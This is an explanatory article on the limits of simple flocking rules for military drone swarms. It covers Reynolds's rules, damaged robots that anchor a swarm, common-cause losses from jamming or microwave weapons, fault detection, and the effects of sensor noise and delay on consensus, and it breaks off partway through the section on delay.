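# Why simple swarm rules fail in military settings

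## Simple swarm rules and the assumptions behind them

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate to pursue a common goal. Armed forces want swarms for reconnaissance, for guarding perimeters and for confusing or overwhelming air defences. Much of the research behind them borrows from flocks of birds, schools of fish and colonies of ants. A popular design gives each robot a few local rules, which are instructions it follows using only what it senses around it or receives from nearby robots. The movement of the whole group arises from the interactions between robots, without being programmed into any of them. Engineers call this emergent behaviour.

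The definition of a swarm above follows *Robotic Swarms*, a brief by Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). They offer it as a working definition because the field has not agreed on one. They set no minimum size, so in theory two robots are enough.

Everyday usage is looser and includes at least two things that are not swarms. The first is a salvo of drones that are piloted separately or fly separate preset routes, and that arrive together because someone timed the launches. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts the reported "swarm attacks" on a Russian airbase, a Syrian military convoy and Saudi oil fields in this class, since the drones did not communicate or cooperate during the strikes. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, also distinguish large salvos from autonomous swarms, which they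 expect "before long". The second is the drone light show, in which a ground computer calculates every trajectory beforehand and monitors each drone's position in flight (Schilling, Schiano and Floreano, 2020, *Vision-based Drone Flocking in Outdoor Environments*).

Drones in a swarm respond to each other's movements. If a gust pushes one drone five metres off course, its neighbours move in response. In a salvo or a light show, the other drones would continue as planned.

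### Reynolds's three rules

Flocking means moving as one group by keeping apart, staying together and matching velocity. The standard recipe for it comes from computer animation. Craig Reynolds, who worked in the graphics division of the computer maker Symbolics, wanted flocks of birds on screen without having to script the path of every bird. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules. In his order of precedence, with the names that engineers now use, they are:

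1. Separation: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Alignment: match the heading and speed of nearby flockmates.
3. Cohesion: stay close to nearby flockmates.

Separation uses only the positions of a boid's neighbours, and alignment uses only their velocities. Reynolds treats alignment as a way to avoid collisions in advance, because a boid that matches its neighbours' velocity keeps roughly constant gaps and is unlikely to hit any of them soon. Cohesion steers a boid toward the average position of its neighbours. The pull is weak deep inside the flock, where that average is close to the boid, and strong at the edge, where all the neighbours are on one side.

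Each of Reynolds's boids responds only to neighbours within a sphere around it, and a neighbour's influence falls off with distance. In an earlier version, every boid steered toward the centre of the whole flock, so a scattered flock converged on one point simultaneously, unlike real birds. When boids steer toward the centre of their nearby neighbours instead, the flock can split around a pillar. The limited view saves computation and also produces the birdlike flocking.

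Within that limited view, though, a boid had perfect information. The software read every object's exact position, orientation and velocity from a database, which no drone has.

### From rules to a velocity command

A drone in a distributed swarm runs a loop. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, break it into four steps: the drone reads its own sensors, exchanges its position and velocity with other members, computes the differences between their states and its own, and derives its next command independently. The command is typically a velocity, and a common way to compute it is a weighted sum:

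$$\mathbf{v}_i = w_g\mathbf{g}_i + w_s\mathbf{s}_i + w_c\mathbf{c}_i + w_a\mathbf{a}_i + w_o\mathbf{o}_i$$

The five terms stand for the goal, spacing, cohesion, alignment and obstacle avoidance, and each weight $w$ sets how strongly its term counts. Let $\mathbf{r}_{ij}$ be the position of neighbour $j$ as measured from drone $i$, and let $n$ be the number of neighbours. One simple version of the terms is then:

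- $\mathbf{g}_i$ is an arrow of length 1 toward the goal.
- $\mathbf{s}_i = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \mathbf{r}_{ij}/\|\mathbf{r}_{ij}\|^2$, a push away from each neighbour that weakens with distance.
- $\mathbf{c}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \mathbf{r}_{ij}$, a pull toward the neighbours' average position.
- $\mathbf{a}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (\mathbf{v}_j - \mathbf{v}_i)$, the average difference between the neighbours' velocities and the drone's own.
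- $\mathbf{o}_i$ is an arrow pointing away from a nearby obstacle, with length one divided by the distance.

If the summed velocity exceeds the drone's maximum speed, the software reduces the speed and keeps the direction, as in *Drone Flocking Optimization using NSGA-II and Principal Component Analysis* (2022).

Designers adapt the flocking rules to their machines. Schilling and colleagues left alignment out, while *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) includes it as a kind of friction between neighbours that damps oscillations. *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (2013) uses a repulsion that grows only linearly as the gap closes, because if it grew more steeply, a small error in measured position could make a robot lurch.

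This example sets up one step for three drones. Schilling and colleagues used the same weights for spacing (7), cohesion (1) and goal (1), and the same top speed of 0.5 metres per second (m/s), on real quadcopters. The alignment weight of 1, the obstacle weight of 2 and the layout are invented. Drone A sits at the origin, B is 2 m to its east and C is 1.5 m to its north. The goal lies far to the east. A and B are flying east at 0.5 m/s, while C lags at 0.1 m/s. A mast stands 2 m east of B, and drones react to obstacles within 3 m.

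B's spacing term, for example, combines pushes from A and C. A is 2 m to the west and contributes a push of 1/2 due east, or (0.50, 0) in east and north components. C is 2.5 m to the north-west and contributes a push of 1/2.5 in the opposite direction, or (0.32, −0.24). The average is (0.41, −0.12), and multiplying by 7 gives (2.87, −0.84). The other entries are calculated the same way.

| Weighted term (east, north), m/s | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C |
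|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | (1.00, 0) | (1.00, 0) | (1.00, 0) |
| Spacing | (−1.75, −2.33) | (2.87, −0.84) | (−1.12, 3.17) |
| Cohesion | (1.00, 0.75) | (−2.00, 0.75) | (1.00, −1.50) |
| Alignment | (−0.20, 0) | (−0.20, 0) | (0.40, 0) |
| Obstacle | 0 | (−1.00, 0) | 0 |
| Sum | (0.05, −1.58) | (0.67, −0.09) | (1.28, 1.67) |
| Command after the speed cap | (0.02, −0.50) | (0.50, −0.07) | (0.30, 0.40) |

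If the drones hold these velocities for a fifth of a second, the gap between A and C grows from 1.50 to 1.68 m, and the other two gaps widen by about 10 cm each. Push and pull between two neighbours balance at a distance of √7 m, or about 2.6 m, so in open air the three would drift toward a triangle with sides of that length, even though that shape isn't written into the program. The real drones, with slightly different conditions, averaged between 2.3 and 2.4 m apart.

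In B's column, the goal's pull and the mast's push are equal and opposite. Alone, B would receive a command of zero and get stuck hovering 2 m short of the mast. With A and C behind it, B instead flies toward the mast at top speed. One such step does not yet cause a crash, because the mast's push doubles when the distance halves.

Reynolds encountered the same problem in 1987. Weighted averaging worked "pretty well" under ordinary conditions, but when two accelerations pointed in nearly opposite directions they cancelled, and the boid could carry on into the obstacle. He replaced the average with a fixed limit on each boid's total acceleration, which the software allocated to the most urgent rule first, so cohesion could go unmet until the danger had passed. He also preferred to steer boids toward a point just beyond the obstacle's edge, because a repulsive field met head-on slows a boid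 without turning it. Drone controllers have often kept the sum and added a correction. *GO-Flock* (2025), for instance, combines its terms linearly and then adjusts the result so that no component pushes a drone toward the nearest obstacle.

### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

Local rules are only one option. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, distinguishes four, ordered from the most centralised to the least:

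- Centralised control: members send information to a central planner, which gives each of them its task.
- Hierarchical control: squad-level controllers direct the members, and higher-level controllers direct the squads.
- Coordination by consensus: members exchange messages and settle on a solution through votes or auctions.
- Emergent coordination: each member reacts to the others, as animals do in a flock. Reynolds's rules belong here.

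The choice of coordination method depends largely on communications and time. Central and hierarchical planners can reach a good plan quickly, but they need enough bandwidth to collect everyone's data and send orders back. Consensus can work with little bandwidth. Emergent coordination needs no direct messages if members can watch one another or leave traces in the environment, as termites do when they build. However, a decentralised group may take many rounds to find the best solution, and its specific actions are harder to predict. Scharre expects swarms to combine these methods, for example by using emergent coordination for close manoeuvre, with a central planner above it and people deciding strategy.

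Many systems called swarms do not use emergent coordination. The US Department of War's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, for example, is software that lets one operator task and manage a mixed fleet (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). In a statement from Dstl, the British government's defence science laboratory, on an army trial with eight drones, Brigadier Kieran Sheldon describes "true swarms" as robots that people command as collaborative groups, which would fit any of Scharre's four models. In *Report on Applied Research Directions and Future Opportunities for Swarm Systems*, written for the Australian Army, Hepworth, Yaxley and colleagues (2022) describe decentralised coordination as the traditional mark of swarming but concede in a footnote that some modern systems include central elements.

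Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet*, are stricter. They report no evidence of true swarming anywhere, and they rule out leader-follower teams as well as a hundred drones under one operator. What they require is a picture of the world on which all members continuously agree. That is closer to consensus than to emergence, and a Reynolds flock, whose members share no such picture, would probably fail their test too. (Bates runs a company that licenses distributed-systems software for national security, so she has a commercial interest in where the line falls.)

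Because of this variety, the weaknesses of local rules are evidence against emergent swarms and the emergent layer of mixed ones, but are largely irrelevant to a fleet that takes all its orders from a ground station. Such a fleet has weaknesses of its own.

### The case for simple rules

The first attraction of a decentralised swarm is that it has no central node for an enemy to destroy, whereas disabling the ground computer of a drone light show ends the show. Scharre argues that an enemy therefore cannot cripple or hijack the whole swarm, though parts remain vulnerable. He compares it to the paratroopers whom the D-Day airdrop scattered over Normandy. The scattering wrecked the Allied plan, yet the Germans found the small dispersed groups nearly impossible to counter. The comparison is suggestive, but those groups consisted of trained soldiers, who could improvise far more than drones following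 three steering rules. The Lowy Institute adds that small losses have little effect on a swarm, a claim that experiments with damaged members have tested.

Local rules also need little communication. If every drone reports to every other, ten drones need 90 one-way links and a hundred need 9,900. Schilling and colleagues removed radio messages between drones. Each of their three quadcopters found its neighbours with four cameras and a neural network, and estimated their positions on board. The team recorded 30 minutes of outdoor flight without a collision, and in three representative flights the drones never came closer than 1.37 m to each other. Such a swarm sends no messages between drones that an enemy could jam. But the trial used only three drones, flying slowly in a horizontal plane, and the team calls the experiments "minimal validation conditions".

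Hepworth and colleagues reason that spreading autonomy over many swarm members lets each have a simpler design and a lower price, so a force could buy in bulk and accept losses. This saving is uncertain, because a robot that follows simple rules may still need complex hardware. For example, the quadcopters that flew without radio messages each carried four cameras and a computer able to run a neural network in real time. Hepworth and colleagues also observe that defence research has moved toward more capable and complex members.

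Finally, a swarm can easily add members. Reynolds noted that herring migrate in schools up to 17 miles long, with millions of fish, and that natural flocks seem to have no size limit. He inferred that the effort each animal spends on flocking hardly depends on the size of the group. His own simulation did not scale this way, because it ran on one computer that compared every boid with every other, so doubling the flock quadrupled the work. In a real swarm, each drone carries its own processor, and if it attends only to a handful of neighbours, another hundred drones on the far side of the formation do not add to its load.

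### What the benefits depend on

Jamming is a form of electronic attack that drowns out radio or satellite-navigation signals so that a receiver cannot pick them up. Yao and colleagues report that GPS jamming caused 46 drones to crash at a drone show in Hong Kong.

Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver treats as real. In GPS spoofing, an attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals at higher power than the real ones. The drone's receiver locks on to them and computes a position the attacker chose.

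A swarm that follows simple local rules can survive losses, operate with little communication, use cheap members and grow easily. These advantages depend on four assumptions, each of which tends to fail in war.

1. Failures are independent of one another and harmless to the rest. A drone that drops out cleanly disappears from its neighbours' averages. A damaged drone that stays in the air remains in those averages, and a single event can disable many members together.
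2. Members sense their neighbours accurately and promptly. Each $\mathbf{r}_{ij}$ in the formula is a measurement, and by the time a drone acts on it the neighbour has moved.
3. Conditions stay as they were when engineers tuned the rules. A spacing weight of 7 suited three quadcopters at half a metre per second, and the formula has no means of changing that weight for strong wind, higher speeds or an enemy who adapts.
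4. Members and their data are honest. A false position enters the average with the same standing as a true one.

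## Damaged members and failures that strike together

The case for a swarm's robustness starts with the low chance that all its robots will fail. If each of ten robots has a 10% chance of failing on a mission, and the failures are unrelated, all ten will fail together once in ten billion missions. But most swarms need more than one survivor, some damaged robots do more harm than lost ones, and many robots can be lost at once. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, observed that researchers often called swarms robust but much less often supported the claim with evidence or analysis.

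Three kinds of failure affect a swarm differently:

- A complete failure takes a robot out altogether. It stops moving and stops signalling, for instance after a loss of power.
- A partial failure leaves a robot active enough to go on influencing its neighbours.
- A common-cause failure is the loss of many members to one event, such as jamming or a shared software fault.

### Dead robots and half-working ones

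Winfield and Nembrini analysed the possible faults of a swarm that stays together by short-range radio and surrounds a beacon. They used failure mode and effect analysis, a standard engineering method for listing every fault a part can have and tracing its effect on the whole system. They considered six faults and five group behaviours, which gave 30 combinations. The fault had no effect on the group in 15 combinations, a minor effect in nine and a serious effect in six.

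In all six serious cases, a robot stays in one place while the others still count it as part of the group. A total loss of power is the worst fault for an individual robot but was the mildest for the swarm, because the other robots treat a silent robot as an obstacle and drive around it.

This qualitative exercise considered only a few faulty robots at a time and excluded disturbances from outside the swarm. Winfield and Nembrini still concluded that the swarm deserved to be called robust, and that its tolerance of faults came "for free" with the design. Winfield's later experiments with Jan Dyre Bjerknes make that conclusion hard to defend.

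### Ten robots and a beacon

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield used ten e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots. Each robot followed two basic rules. It turned away from anything too close, and if it went 2.5 seconds without doing so, it turned toward the middle of the group, which it estimated from its neighbours' infrared flashes.

The swarm had to reach an infrared beacon, although no robot could measure the beacon's direction. Each robot could sense only whether the beacon's light reached it or another robot blocked the light. Robots in the light kept a slightly larger distance from others than robots in the shade did. This difference made the whole group move toward the beacon at about 12 cm a minute. The effect needs at least five robots, so it is a clear case of emergent behaviour.

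The experimenters then made robots fail. Some shut down completely, while others lost their motors but kept sensing and flashing. The team ran each case ten times and measured how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear. The baseline in the table is the time the swarm would need to pass a failed robot that did not slow it down.

| Failure | Mean time to leave the failed robots behind | Standard deviation |
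|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no slowdown | 328 s | 174 s |
| One dead robot | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot with dead motors and live signals | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots with dead motors and live signals | 1,279 s | none given; only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

One dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, which is well within the variation between runs. One robot whose motors had failed but which still sent signals delayed it by nine minutes. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four runs out of ten, and in the other six it left up to three healthy robots behind. The mean escape time of 1,279 seconds presumably excludes the failed runs, which have no escape time, and so understates the damage.

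Bjerknes and Winfield call the escape "self-repair". *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016) describes the term as somewhat misleading, because the swarm leaves the failed robots behind without repairing them.

### How a half-working robot anchors the group

The robot with dead motors harms the swarm through the cohesion rule. It keeps flashing, so its neighbours include it when they estimate the middle of the group. Whenever a healthy robot has drifted forward for 2.5 seconds without a near miss, it turns back toward this middle, which the stationary robot has shifted to the rear. The swarm can get free only if its drift toward the beacon overcomes this pull. A completely dead robot emits no light, so it exerts no pull.

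Millard describes one run in which the experimenters disabled a robot's motors after 300 seconds. Two healthy robots broke away and then partly blocked the beacon's light from the others, which weakened the drift that might have freed the others. The main group escaped only after those two moved aside, and it left a healthy robot behind.

The velocity formula in the previous section has the same weakness. Take the weights from the worked example there (1 for the goal, 1 for cohesion, 7 for spacing) and let six drones fly east. One of them stops in mid-air and continues to broadcast its position. Each of the other five averages over five neighbours, so a stopped drone $d$ metres behind contributes a backward pull of $d/5$ from cohesion and a forward push of $7/(5d)$ from spacing. The forces among the five moving drones cancel out across the group. If they fly as one compact clump, they come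 to a halt where

$$\frac{d}{5}-\frac{7}{5d}=1,$$

which is about 6 m past the stopped drone. They get away only if they lose contact with it before that point. A short sensing range therefore helps here, although it hurts elsewhere.

A quadcopter with dead motors falls, so the closest equivalents among aerial drones are one that hovers because its navigation has failed and one that has landed but still transmits. It is unclear how often either happens in military use.

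The anchoring effect also occurs without the beacon rules. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, reproduced it in simulated swarms of 25 to 60 robots that try to hold a set distance from every neighbour they see. They froze some of the robots and measured how well the healthy ones lined up their headings. The more robots they froze, the longer the rest took to line up, if they did so at all. For a given share of frozen robots, larger swarms seemed to be affected more, though they also lined up more slowly when every robot worked.

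How well a swarm tolerates damaged members also depends on its task. Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish teamwork, which needs several robots to interact, from parallel work, which any one robot could finish alone and the others only speed up. *Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) simulated robots that fetch items and return them to a base. In an open arena with satellite positioning, each robot worked more or less alone. Swarms of ten in which 20 to 60% of the members had failing motors still collected a median of 9 to 11 items per healthy robot, against 10 without faults. When the robots had to form a chain back to the base to locate themselves, and 60% had failing sensors, the healthy robots' median fell from 10 to 5. So drones that each search their own patch of ground should tolerate damaged members far better than drones that must move as a group.

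### Why more robots can make it worse

To estimate how long a swarm lasts, Bjerknes and Winfield borrow the k-out-of-N model from reliability engineering. A system of $N$ parts works as long as at least $k$ of them do. If robots fail independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, each one still works at time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the chance that at least $k$ still work is

$$P(k,N,t)=\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\left(e^{-\lambda t}\right)^{i}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)^{N-i}.$$

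The rate $\lambda$ is one divided by the mean time between failures. Bjerknes and Winfield used a mean time of eight hours, a figure from another group's two-year study of 13 robots. For a swarm of ten e-pucks that needs at least five working, the formula gives a reliability of 99.5% after 100 minutes, 84% after four hours and 29% after eight.

So far, adding robots helps, because each one is another spare. The picture changes once failed robots hold the others back. The beacon swarm slows down as it grows, with a speed of $v=C/\sqrt{N}$, and its diameter increases as $d=D\sqrt{N}$, where $C$ and $D$ are constants. A robot can fail anywhere between the front and the rear, so on average the swarm must travel half its diameter to get clear. The escape time is then

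$$t_s=\frac{d}{2v}=\frac{D\sqrt{N}}{2C/\sqrt{N}}=\frac{D}{2C}\,N.$$

It grows in proportion to the number of robots. The trials with ten robots took 879 seconds, so the constant is 87.9 seconds per robot.

Doubling the swarm therefore doubles the number of robots that can fail and also doubles the time in which they can do it. The failures to expect during one escape roughly quadruple, at least while they are few. The number that the swarm can tolerate only doubles, if it is a fixed share of the members. Bjerknes and Winfield put that share at 10%, because their ten robots always got away from one anchoring robot and often failed to get away from two. With their constants, the model gives these values:

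| Robots | Escape time | Failures tolerated | Failures expected during the escape | Modelled reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 1 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 min | 2 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 min | 4 | 4.6 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 147 min | 10 | 26 | below 0.001 |

Better hardware postpones the problem. With 24 hours between failures, the figure that a follow-up to the 13-robot study reported, the swarm can grow to 70 robots before its reliability drops to 0.9. (Bjerknes and Winfield call this a four-fold increase in time between failures, but from 8 to 24 hours it is three-fold.)

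The exact numbers deserve little trust, as Bjerknes and Winfield admit. They have no evidence that the 10% tolerance holds beyond ten robots, and they assume a round swarm that keeps its shape as it grows. They took the eight-hour figure from other machines and suspect that e-pucks fail more often because of a poor battery connector. They also model every failure as the worst kind, in which the motors die but the robot keeps signalling. Each reliability value covers a single escape, so reliability over a long mission could be lower than the table's values.

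The direction of the result is more robust. Even if a flock did not slow down as it grew, so that its escape time increased only with $\sqrt{N}$, the expected failures would still overtake the tolerated ones at about 120 robots, compared with about 35 in the original model. An earlier and cruder model by Winfield and Nembrini also favored small swarms. It assumed that a single anchoring robot defeats the whole swarm. With a 10% chance of complete failure and a 0.1% chance of motor failure per robot, the most reliable swarm had three or four members, a finding they presented with a "clear health warning".

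Bjerknes and Winfield argue that one counterexample is enough to refute the belief that swarms are robust and scalable by default. The logic is sound, but one counterexample doesn't show how many swarms share the problem. A swarm is at risk if it has to move as a group, its members keep responding to damaged neighbours, and it takes longer to break away from them as it grows.

### One event, many losses

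The k-out-of-N formula multiplies the robots' separate chances of survival, which is valid only if the robots fail independently. In war, an enemy has strong reason to look for ways to cause linked failures.

Suppose ten drones set out, each has a 10% chance of being lost, and at least five must survive. If the losses are independent, fewer than five survive in about 1.5 missions out of 10,000. Now add a 5% chance of a single event that disables all ten. The chance of defeat becomes

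$$0.05+0.95\times 0.00015\approx 0.050,$$

or about 5%, which is more than 300 times higher. Sending twenty drones instead of ten would push the independent part below one in a trillion and leave the 5% untouched.

Loss records may give little warning of this. If the shared event accounted for half of each drone's 10% risk, the force would still lose one drone in ten on average, just as it would if losses were independent. It would have a 60% chance of flying ten missions without meeting the event.

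Mass-produced drones share a design, a radio band, satellite signals and a patch of sky, so a single cause can make many of them fail at once. One reason Winfield and Nembrini list for calling a swarm robust is that it is fully distributed and "therefore has no common-mode failure point", which is true only of command. The GPS jamming at the Hong Kong drone show hit dozens of drones through the same signal. A software fault, like the one in the US Air Force's Golden Horde test of networked bombs, can affect every member that runs the same code.

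High-power microwave weapons are built to cause this kind of loss. They direct a burst of electromagnetic energy at electronics, which can do anything from jamming a device to physically destroying its circuits, according to ASME's *High-Powered Microwaves Knock Drones from the Sky*. Epirus (2025), the American maker of the Leonidas system, announced that it had disabled all 61 drones flown against it in a demonstration on 26 August 2025. The company says a single pulse disabled the 49 drones in the final scenario. Defence Industry Europe's *Epirus Leonidas destroys 49 drones in largest swarm test at Camp Atterbury* reports that officials from the US military and other nations watched the event in Indiana. Unmanned Airspace notes that Axios says it was the only news outlet invited.

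A manufacturer's demonstration of its own product is weak evidence of how often the weapon would succeed in combat, but it illustrates why spare members may not protect a swarm. The pulse acts on circuits, so it matters little whether the 49 drones coordinated or merely flew together. Flocking rules could even help the defender, because cohesion keeps the members close enough for one beam to cover many of them.

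A force could spread its drones out, shield their electronics or mix several designs so that no single weakness is shared by every drone. Each measure reduces some of the swarm's advantages. Widely spaced drones have trouble sensing their neighbours, shielding adds weight, and a mixed fleet loses some of the savings from buying one cheap model in bulk.

### Robots that check one another

For partial failures, Bjerknes and Winfield recommend something like an immune system, in which robots detect failed neighbours and limit their influence. Self-reporting is not enough, because a robot with a broken radio cannot report its fault, and a robot whose wheels slip may have no sensor reading that shows it. A regular "I am alive" signal does not reveal the harmful failures, because a robot that is anchoring the swarm keeps sending it.

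The natural alternative is to watch how neighbours move, but a moving camera mixes the robot's own motion with theirs. Shefi and colleagues borrow a solution from locusts, which walk in short bursts. Each robot pauses from time to time to watch its neighbours. If a neighbour moves too little for the whole time it is in view during a pause, the robot classes it as faulty and avoids it after setting off again. A healthy robot that is pausing looks like a broken one, so pauses must be short, and robots respond to suspects partly at random to limit the harm from mistakes. Shefi and colleagues report "dramatic improvements" in resilience, in simulations where cameras had no pixel errors and robots always recognised one another when visible. The method would also need changes for fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air.

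*Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2024) describes a way to detect gradual wear instead of sudden breakdowns. Each robot records its speed, turning rate and power use six times a second and cuts the record into five-second samples. A sample gains points if it resembles the robot's own last 50 seconds and loses points if it resembles what the other robots have been doing. A high score means the robot keeps behaving in a way its neighbours do not, so the software flags it as faulty. The software detects worn sensors in the same way, using a separate record of how far robots can sense one another.

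In simulated foraging by up to 20 robots, this detector kept the swarm at 70 to 97% of its fault-free performance on average. When one robot out of ten wore out, the basic version flagged it for 64 to 85% of the time it was faulty, with a median false-alarm rate of zero. Versions that had stored examples of earlier faults flagged it for 79 to 100% of that time, but the most heavily trained version for sensors raised many false alarms in further tests.

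O'Keeffe points out that methods that compare drones with their neighbours cannot easily detect a fault that affects most of the swarm, because the majority defines what counts as normal. This matters in war, where jamming could slow all ten drones alike and none would stand out. He suggests adding models of normal behaviour learned beforehand. These might detect the fault, but they would not get the disabled drones working again.

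Switching off a faulty robot should help with the anchoring problem, but it leaves the robot in the way. In the e-puck trials, a silent robot held the swarm for 387 seconds and a signalling one for 879. In O'Keeffe's later simulations, abandoned robots became obstacles, and healthy robots that spent time steering around them were more likely to break down nearby. The clusters grew and in some cases sealed off whole corridors.

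O'Keeffe compared this approach with one that sends worn robots back to base while they can still drive. With the same detector, robots that returned early collected more items in ten of eleven settings, usually 64 to 209% more. That comparison favours early return, because the detector triggers sooner than is ideal for shutting robots down. Compared with a shutdown policy that had perfect, well-timed detection, early return's results were mostly within a few percent, but ranged from 78% worse to 50% better. Early return also saves the hardware, but it needs a safe base within reach. He notes that the farther away the base is, the sooner a robot must turn back. Drones deep in hostile territory could therefore have to leave with only slight wear, shrinking the swarm when it most needs them.

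All of this takes away some of the simplicity that made local rules attractive. O'Keeffe's detector compares 300 readings of each of four quantities for every robot, so in a swarm of ten, each member must receive about 10,800 numbers from the others every 50 seconds. The detector also relies on members to report their data honestly, and it has more than a dozen settings, which he chose by hand after an automatic search gave poor results. Millard's robots go further and simulate their neighbours on board, then compare the predicted movement with what they observe. He keeps control local but explicitly drops the requirement that each robot be simple. Swarms that fly without radio messages, as Schilling's quadcopters did, could not run O'Keeffe's detector in its present form.

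## Noisy sensors, delays and lost messages

A swarm can fail even when every drone works, because each one acts on an estimate of where its neighbours are. The estimate contains random error. It is also old, because the neighbour keeps moving while its position passes through a GPS receiver, a radio and a processor. Sometimes the message carrying the position never arrives. Random error mostly makes the swarm ragged, whereas delay can make it oscillate and lost messages can split it. None of this requires an enemy to send false positions.

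### Random error

The simplest model of a flock with random error comes from physics. In 1995, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, reduced flocking to alignment alone. Their particles all move at the same constant speed in a square whose opposite edges join, so that a particle leaving on the right comes back on the left. At each step, every particle takes the average direction of all particles within a fixed radius $r$, including itself, and adds a random error:

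$$\theta_i(t+1)=\langle\theta(t)\rangle_r+\Delta\theta_i .$$

The error $\Delta\theta_i$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\eta/2$ and $\eta/2$, so $\eta$ measures the noise. At $\eta=2\pi$ the new direction is completely random. To measure order, Vicsek and colleagues added up all $N$ velocities and divided the length of the result by $N$ times the common speed $v$:

$$v_a=\frac{1}{Nv}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{v}_i\right| .$$

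This is 1 if all particles move the same way and close to 0 if they move at random.

At high density and low noise, all 300 particles settled into a common direction, although nothing in the rule favours one. As the noise rose, $v_a$ fell, and beyond a critical level the common direction disappeared. Reducing the density at a fixed noise level had the same effect. When a particle has many neighbours, their errors largely cancel, so it starts each step with a good estimate of the group's direction. With only one or two neighbours, it copies most of their error.

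Vicsek and colleagues put the critical noise for a very large system at about 2.9 radians, or heading errors of up to 83° to either side, even when each particle has only 1.3 neighbours on average. A drone that measures its velocity by GPS should have much smaller errors. Noise in heading alone is therefore unlikely to break up a dense flock, and low density is the more practical worry. A force that spreads its drones out to protect them from a microwave weapon also moves them toward the disordered side of the transition.

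Physicists disagree about whether order fades gradually or collapses at a threshold. Vicsek and colleagues found a gradual change. According to *Self-Propelled Collective Motion with Multiplicative Scalar Noise* (2024), later work showed that the change is abrupt at high speed and density, and only looks gradual at low speed and density because the simulated systems were too small. But the review *Interplay of sync and swarm* (2025) describes the change as still continuous in the limit of very low speed. A sudden collapse would give an operator less warning. However, the dispute concerns systems of many thousands of particles, and in a swarm of thirty the threshold would be blurred either way.

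Chen (2014) proved in *Small noise may diversify collective motion in Vicsek model* that the model switches between order and disorder infinitely many times at any noise level and any density, so no amount of noise is low enough to guarantee lasting order. However, the proof covers unlimited time and doesn't show that order would break down within the minutes a drone's battery lasts.

Vicsek's particles have no size and cannot collide, so the model leaves out separation, the rule that noise affects most. In the velocity formula used earlier, a neighbour 2 m away contributes a push of 1/2 before weighting. If the drone measures the gap as 0.5 m, the push rises to 2. If it measures 3.5 m, an equal error in the other direction, the push falls only to 0.29. The errors do not cancel, because the average of the two pushes is more than twice the correct one. With the linear repulsion in *Flocking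 algorithm for autonomous flying robots*, equal and opposite errors do cancel as long as both readings stay within its range, which is another reason to prefer it.

Sensor accuracy also limits how tightly a flock can fly. In that work, half the GPS readings were within 2.5 m of the true position. Schilling's camera-guided quadcopters flew 2.3 to 2.4 m apart, which would be unsafe with errors that large.

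### Delay

Averaging over more neighbours reduces random error but not the error caused by delay. Suppose a flock flies at 4 m/s and positions arrive one second late. Each drone compares its own current position with its neighbours' old ones, so every neighbour appears 4 m further back than it is. Averaging over twenty neighbours leaves the error at 4 m, because it is the same for each.

Delay also makes drones overshoot. Suppose the drones in a group are meant to fly at the same altitude, and each one hears all the others. For each neighbour, a drone climbs or descends at 0.1 m/s per metre of difference in altitude, and it adds these corrections together. In a group of ten, a drone 2 m above the average descends at 2 m/s. If its information is 0.4 s old, it descends 0.8 m before it starts to slow down. In a group of a hundred, the corrections add up to ten times as much, so the same drone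 descends at 20 m/s. After 0.4 s it is 6 m below the average, and its next correction is three times as large as the first.

Reza Olfati-Saber and Richard Murray found the exact limit in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004). Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, restate it for members that follow the rule

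$$\dot{x}_i(t)=\sum_j a_{ij}\left[x_j(t-\tau)-x_i(t-\tau)\right],$$

where $x_i$ is the quantity to agree on, $a_{ij}$ is the gain (how strongly member $i$ reacts to member $j$) and $\tau$ is the delay, which is the same for everyone. If links work equally in both directions and connect the whole group, the members agree on their average from any starting point if and only if

$$\tau<\frac{\pi}{2\lambda}.$$

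Here $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix with a row and a column for each member. Each diagonal entry is the total gain of one member's links, and each other entry is the gain of the link between two members, with a minus sign. The eigenvalues are the rates at which the group would remove different patterns of disagreement if there were no delay. The largest belongs to the pattern that the group corrects fastest, which is also the first to overshoot.

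The result is easy to derive when all $N$ drones receive each other's messages and respond with the same gain $a$. The corrections add up, so a drone's height $\delta$ above the average obeys $\dot\delta(t)=-Na\,\delta(t-\tau)$, which means $\lambda=Na$. At the boundary between settling and diverging, the drone oscillates with constant amplitude, as $\delta=\cos\omega t$. Substituting this into the equation gives $\omega=Na$ and $\omega\tau=\pi/2$, so the longest tolerable delay is $\pi/(2Na)$, a quarter of the oscillation's period.

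With a gain of 0.1 per second per neighbour, ten drones can tolerate a delay of 1.57 s, but a hundred can tolerate only 0.16 s. The tolerable delay does not shrink this way if each drone averages the corrections instead of adding them, a rule Fax and Murray introduced for vehicle formations. In the table, drones that average the corrections use a total gain of 0.9 per second, the same as drones that add them in a group of ten.

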